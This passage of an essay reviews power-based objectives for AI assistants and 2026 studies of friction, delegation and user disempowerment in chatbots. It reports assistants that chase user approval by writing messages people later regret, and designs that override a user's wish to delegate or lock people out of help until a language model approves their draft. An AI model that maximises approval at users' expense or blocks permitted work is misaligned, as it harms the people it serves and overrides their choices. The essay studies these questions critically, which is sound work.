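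Overestimating people's abilities causes different problems. If the model assumes that tenants can complete a 40-page form when they can't, the system will count power they don't have. Heitzig and Potham warn that training can produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which they call "wishful thinking", and they call for independent experts to look for this problem.

The list of goals also affects how much each choice counts. If it distinguishes sixteen wallpapers but only four flats, the choice of wallpaper again counts for more than the choice of flat. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The weighting then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, which someone still has to choose.

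More seriously, the objective shares out amounts of power regardless of which decisions belong to whom. Suppose Ana has three bits of power from the rest of her life, Omar has one, and deciding where Ana lives would give whoever decides it two more. With ξ at 1, letting Ana decide scores 0.91, while letting Omar decide scores 2 because it leaves them with three bits each.

A designer could prevent this by restricting each person's possible goals to her own life. But the designer would then have to decide what belongs to each person's private sphere, as Sen does in his theorem when he makes each reader decisive about his own reading. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's power over one another.

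### Making it practical

The theory assumes a finite world in which no situation recurs. Exact calculation works backwards from every possible ending, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a city. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop ways to estimate power in larger settings and want tests with real people. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a related calculation can work on a larger scale. Its agents seek states from which they can carry out many skills, and they learned to build a house in the game Crafter. But these agents maximise their own power, which is easier than estimating what many different people could do.

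Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a limit instead of a goal. An assistant could serve its user in any way that didn't reduce people's total long-term power. This would remove much of the pressure to keep increasing the score, but it wouldn't protect Ana, who could still lose a choice if others gained enough power to offset her loss.

They also suggest letting the system learn which goals people probably have and give those more weight. This might make it a more useful assistant, but it would weaken the protection that neutrality provides. If flats A and B count equally, Ana loses a full bit when B is withdrawn. If the system puts a weight of 95% on A and 5% on B, she loses only 0.07 bits, and even a small gain for somebody else could justify withdrawing B.

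## Experiments that put effort back into AI assistance

When an assistant asks Ana to confirm an irreversible order, she does slightly more work but is more likely to get what she wants. This extra work is a kind of *friction*, meaning time, effort or interruption between a person and a result. In 2026, several research groups tested whether adding friction keeps people involved in work they would otherwise hand to an AI.

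Some friction is the activity itself. Walking round two flats takes Ana an afternoon, but it is how she finds out which one she wants. Other friction gives her time to reconsider, such as a day's wait before a lease becomes binding. A 40-page form only gets in her way. All of these take time, so a designer who measures only time can't tell them apart.

### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

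Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI, and six with chatbots that added different kinds of friction. After each paragraph, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.

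| Version | How it worked | Ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The person wrote alone | +2.71 |
| Questions only | The chatbot replied only with questions that tested the person's ideas | +2.25 |
| Long prompts | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 |
| One sentence | Each reply was a single sentence | +1.38 |
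| Timer | The person moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | +1.21 |
| Own answer first | The person drafted an answer before seeing the chatbot's | +1.04 |
| Four keys | The reply was readable only while the person held down 1, 2, 9 and 0 | +1.00 |

All six kinds of friction also increased workload and time. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the long-prompt version.

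When participants later tried to reproduce their paragraphs, they scored 0.88 out of 1 for those they had written alone and 0.38 for those written with the ordinary chatbot. Five of the six kinds of friction improved recall, and the questions-only version improved it most. Drafting an answer first did not improve it, perhaps because the chatbot could then write a complete paragraph for people to adopt. Only the questions-only and one-sentence versions made people significantly better at recognising their own sentences.

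The ownership ratings don't distinguish useful effort from obstruction. Holding down four keys doesn't help anyone develop an argument about nuclear power, but it raised ownership ratings by a full point. One participant said of the timer version, "I just wrote it myself." Another was too busy dealing with the "sudden loss of info" to develop any ideas. Some participants also got around the rules, for example by padding short prompts with repeated letters.

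Writing alone gave the highest ownership and the best recall, and on average it was faster than any of the six friction versions. This counts against adding friction, but the tasks were short and needed no outside knowledge, so the AI had little to contribute. The results might be quite different for a long report.

The same friction can also help one person and obstruct another. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI tool to think up products for students. One version hid every second word of the AI's ideas, another revealed the words slowly, and a third described the ideas in cryptic metaphors. One designer used the slow version's delays to come up with her own ideas. Another, who had copied the ordinary version's output word for word, disliked all three altered versions and said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on."

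Kocaballi and colleagues call this difference "friction disposition" and suggest that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. The study had only six participants, too few to establish that. They all tried the versions in the same order, with the metaphors last, so tiredness may explain why one designer gave up on the metaphors.

A person's needs can also change during a single task. One of Chen and Gero's participants already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so the chatbot's questions didn't help. Someone who had not yet formed a view might have needed those questions.

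### Effort compared with waiting

Friction usually slows people down, so its benefits might come from the delay alone. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of friction and delay in *Who Thinks First?*. Their 398 participants wrote essays about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot that would write text for them from the start.

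The other two groups began with a tutoring chatbot. People in the effort group got the ordinary chatbot once a language model judged that their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. People in the timed group were each paired with someone in the effort group and got the ordinary chatbot after the same number of minutes, regardless of their own draft. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half of the passages contained errors.

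| Average | Ordinary chatbot | Effort group | Timed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who were required to make an effort did not differ significantly from the timed group in how much they copied or how long they wrote. They did send more prompts and judge the passages faster, with no significant loss of accuracy. This is some evidence that early effort helps people understand a subject, but it doesn't show that effort explains all the benefits of friction.

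A delay doesn't guarantee that people use it to think. Of the 60 people in the timed group who received the ordinary chatbot before they finished, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing. They had time to develop their ideas, but the chatbot became available whether or not they had.

The comparison has weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting the ordinary chatbot on schedule. Both delayed groups also had a tutor that the ordinary group lacked. The tutor may explain why they copied less, especially since the effort group sent about four-fifths of its prompts to the tutor.

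The effort group also didn't report significantly more control or ownership than the ordinary group. Chen and Gero's participants may have noticed a larger difference because they tried every version and could compare them.

### Better work, less satisfied users

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of friction that helps people plan. They asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, half had to fill in panels about their reader, message and goals, then choose how to divide the task. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

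A language model scored the briefs from 1 to 4. People who had used the panels scored 0.09 higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second. Human raters assessed a smaller sample and found a gap of more than 0.4 on both briefs, but they saw the original layout, which may have influenced them. People who had used the panels also wrote clearer instructions to the AI for the second brief, which suggests they had learned something from using them.

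Users, however, rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt slightly less in control, even though the panels had prompted them to spell out what they wanted. The first brief took them 27.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for the others, and was more mentally demanding.

Three days later, 65% of participants who had used the panels could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the rest. Only about half of all participants returned for this test, and naming a topic doesn't require much understanding of it.

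The users had some reason for their view of the panels. They had spent 70% longer on a brief that was only slightly better by the language model's scores, and they couldn't see the improvement because they never found out what they would have written without the panels. A rating taken straight after the task captures the extra effort much better than the benefit.

### Friction and delegation in real conversations

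People often meet friction in AI assistance that designers didn't put there. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from April and May 2026. They counted anything that slowed users down as friction, including misunderstandings and factual errors, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those cases, the user and the AI both contributed, for example when a vague request led to a wrong guess.

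This friction was often productive, meaning it led to clarification, refinement or learning. When users responded by challenging the AI's reasoning, the outcome was productive 81.5% of the time. Users who do this are probably already thinking hard about the problem, so the figure doesn't prove that the friction helped. But it does suggest that friction is more useful when people can do something about it, which they can't when a timer hides the text.

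Shao and colleagues also found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. But someone can direct an assistant throughout a conversation and still let it make the decisions that matter most to her, such as what to write to her partner.

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this kind of delegation in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation has *disempowerment potential* if it could lead to any of these. The researchers measured potential because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or what she did afterwards.

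Under this definition, neither asking for advice nor losing a skill such as navigating by the stars is disempowering in itself. Agency isn't enough for empowerment, because someone can act effectively on values that another person has pressed on them.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for a problem of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,500, users had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

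Those rates probably underestimate actual harm, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot. The rates of potential harm are less certain and could be too high or too low, because they depend on a language model's assessment of single conversations.

### What happens when approval is the objective

The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to people's beliefs, values or actions.

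This is a problem for an objective built on user approval. Suppose Lena asks for help with a difficult message to her sister, and that users approve of a finished message 80% of the time but of a question about what they want to say only 70% of the time. An assistant that maximises approval will write the message, even if Lena would have been happier a week later with her own words.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who want reassurance may rate any reply highly. Some users may also have had good reasons to defer to the AI. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and each covered a whole conversation.

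User ratings reflect some harms. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more than average, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings are therefore most useful as a warning when people can recognise the harm before they rate the conversation.

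Developers also rarely train an assistant on raw approval alone. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers in either direction, so the model offered little protection against them.

### Testing assistants for support of agency

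Developers could instead measure directly whether an assistant supports agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests per behaviour. Language models wrote the requests and scored the replies.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values instead of steering her towards conventional benefits | 42.1% |
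| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's partner | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

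The first behaviour is close to respecting a user's right to be wrong. In these tests, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant should help her act on that. A single average would hide how much models differ on this behaviour. Anthropic's models had the best scores overall but the worst here, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2%.

Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest in the comparison, were much more likely than most older models to ask clarifying questions. But on social boundaries, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 12.7%, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't apply to the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

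Some of the tests also reward the assistant for asking more effort of users than they may want to make. An experienced user might prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. In the tests of important decisions, the user explicitly asks the assistant to decide and gives reasons, such as stress, but the assistant scores well if it overrides her wish not to choose.

### Who decides how much effort is good for people

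Making users put in more effort can itself be paternalistic. Designers who make a chatbot answer only with questions assume that the user ought to work out her own argument, though she may just want to finish the essay. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even when it is meant to help. That warning applies equally to an assistant whose designers value effort more than the user does.

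A designer could reply that every assistant needs some default behavior, and that one which writes the whole essay at once also influences people. That is a good reason to choose defaults carefully, but it doesn't justify locking people out. In Su and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 107 people in the effort group never unlocked the ordinary chatbot because their drafts didn't meet the standard. If a housing office used the same method, Ana could sign for flat B only after passing a language model's check on whether she had thought about it enough.

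Friction also burdens some people more than others. The panels that Kewenig and colleagues tested added about 11 minutes to a brief, which is harder to spare for someone with two jobs. Some participants said they needed more time to learn the panels, or more expertise to choose between the goals on offer. Many people who can use only one hand cannot hold down four keys.

The experiments probably understate this burden, because almost all of Su and colleagues' participants had a degree and all of Kewenig and colleagues' participants spoke English as their first language. Friction could also be dangerous for people in a crisis. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and advises putting these users' immediate safety first.

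A designer might adjust the friction to each person to try to solve both problems. Su and colleagues suggest that future systems could take account of a user's expertise, the stakes and how much she has relied on AI before. But the designer would then be optimising again, and would need a score for the right amount of effort.

Suppose the score rises with ownership and falls with time. In Chen and Gero's results, writing alone gave more ownership and took less time than any of the six friction versions, so it would score higher than all six whatever weights the designer picked. The system would therefore never choose friction. It would offer either the ordinary chatbot or no chatbot, depending on how many minutes the designer thinks a point of ownership is worth.

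Adding the quality of the writing to the score might change the result, but somebody would also have to decide how much weight to give it. Even obstruction raised users' sense of ownership, so a system rewarded for ownership could increase its score by being tiresome to use. Sturgeon and colleagues created a benchmark themselves, and they say developers shouldn't try to maximise scores on it.

### Friction with an off switch

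Friction is easier to defend when people choose it. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and helping directly. ChatGPT has offered something similar since July 2025, when OpenAI introduced Study Mode, which guides users through a problem step by step. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend that designers explain what friction is for and let people opt out, though they recognise that making it easy to opt out may defeat the purpose.

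People don't always switch to the ordinary chatbot when they can. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the tutor stayed on after the ordinary chatbot became available, until the participant switched. Of the 98 people in the effort group who could have switched, only 46 asked the ordinary chatbot for anything. Some of the others had probably almost finished their essays, but the result still suggests that some people will keep a default that requires some effort even when they are free to switch.

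Others put in as little effort as they can. Kewenig and colleagues offered a bonus for the best briefs, but 40% of participants gave the AI a prompt for the second brief that copied much of the task's wording. Few of them would be likely to turn on extra friction. None of these experiments let people choose beforehand whether to have it, so they can't show how many would.

Someone who expects to be tempted could turn friction on for a limited period, much as gamblers use GAMSTOP. A student might ask her assistant not to write essays for her until the end of term. The designer who wanted ideas so that she could move on would probably leave friction off, and a right to be wrong covers that choice even if her work suffers.
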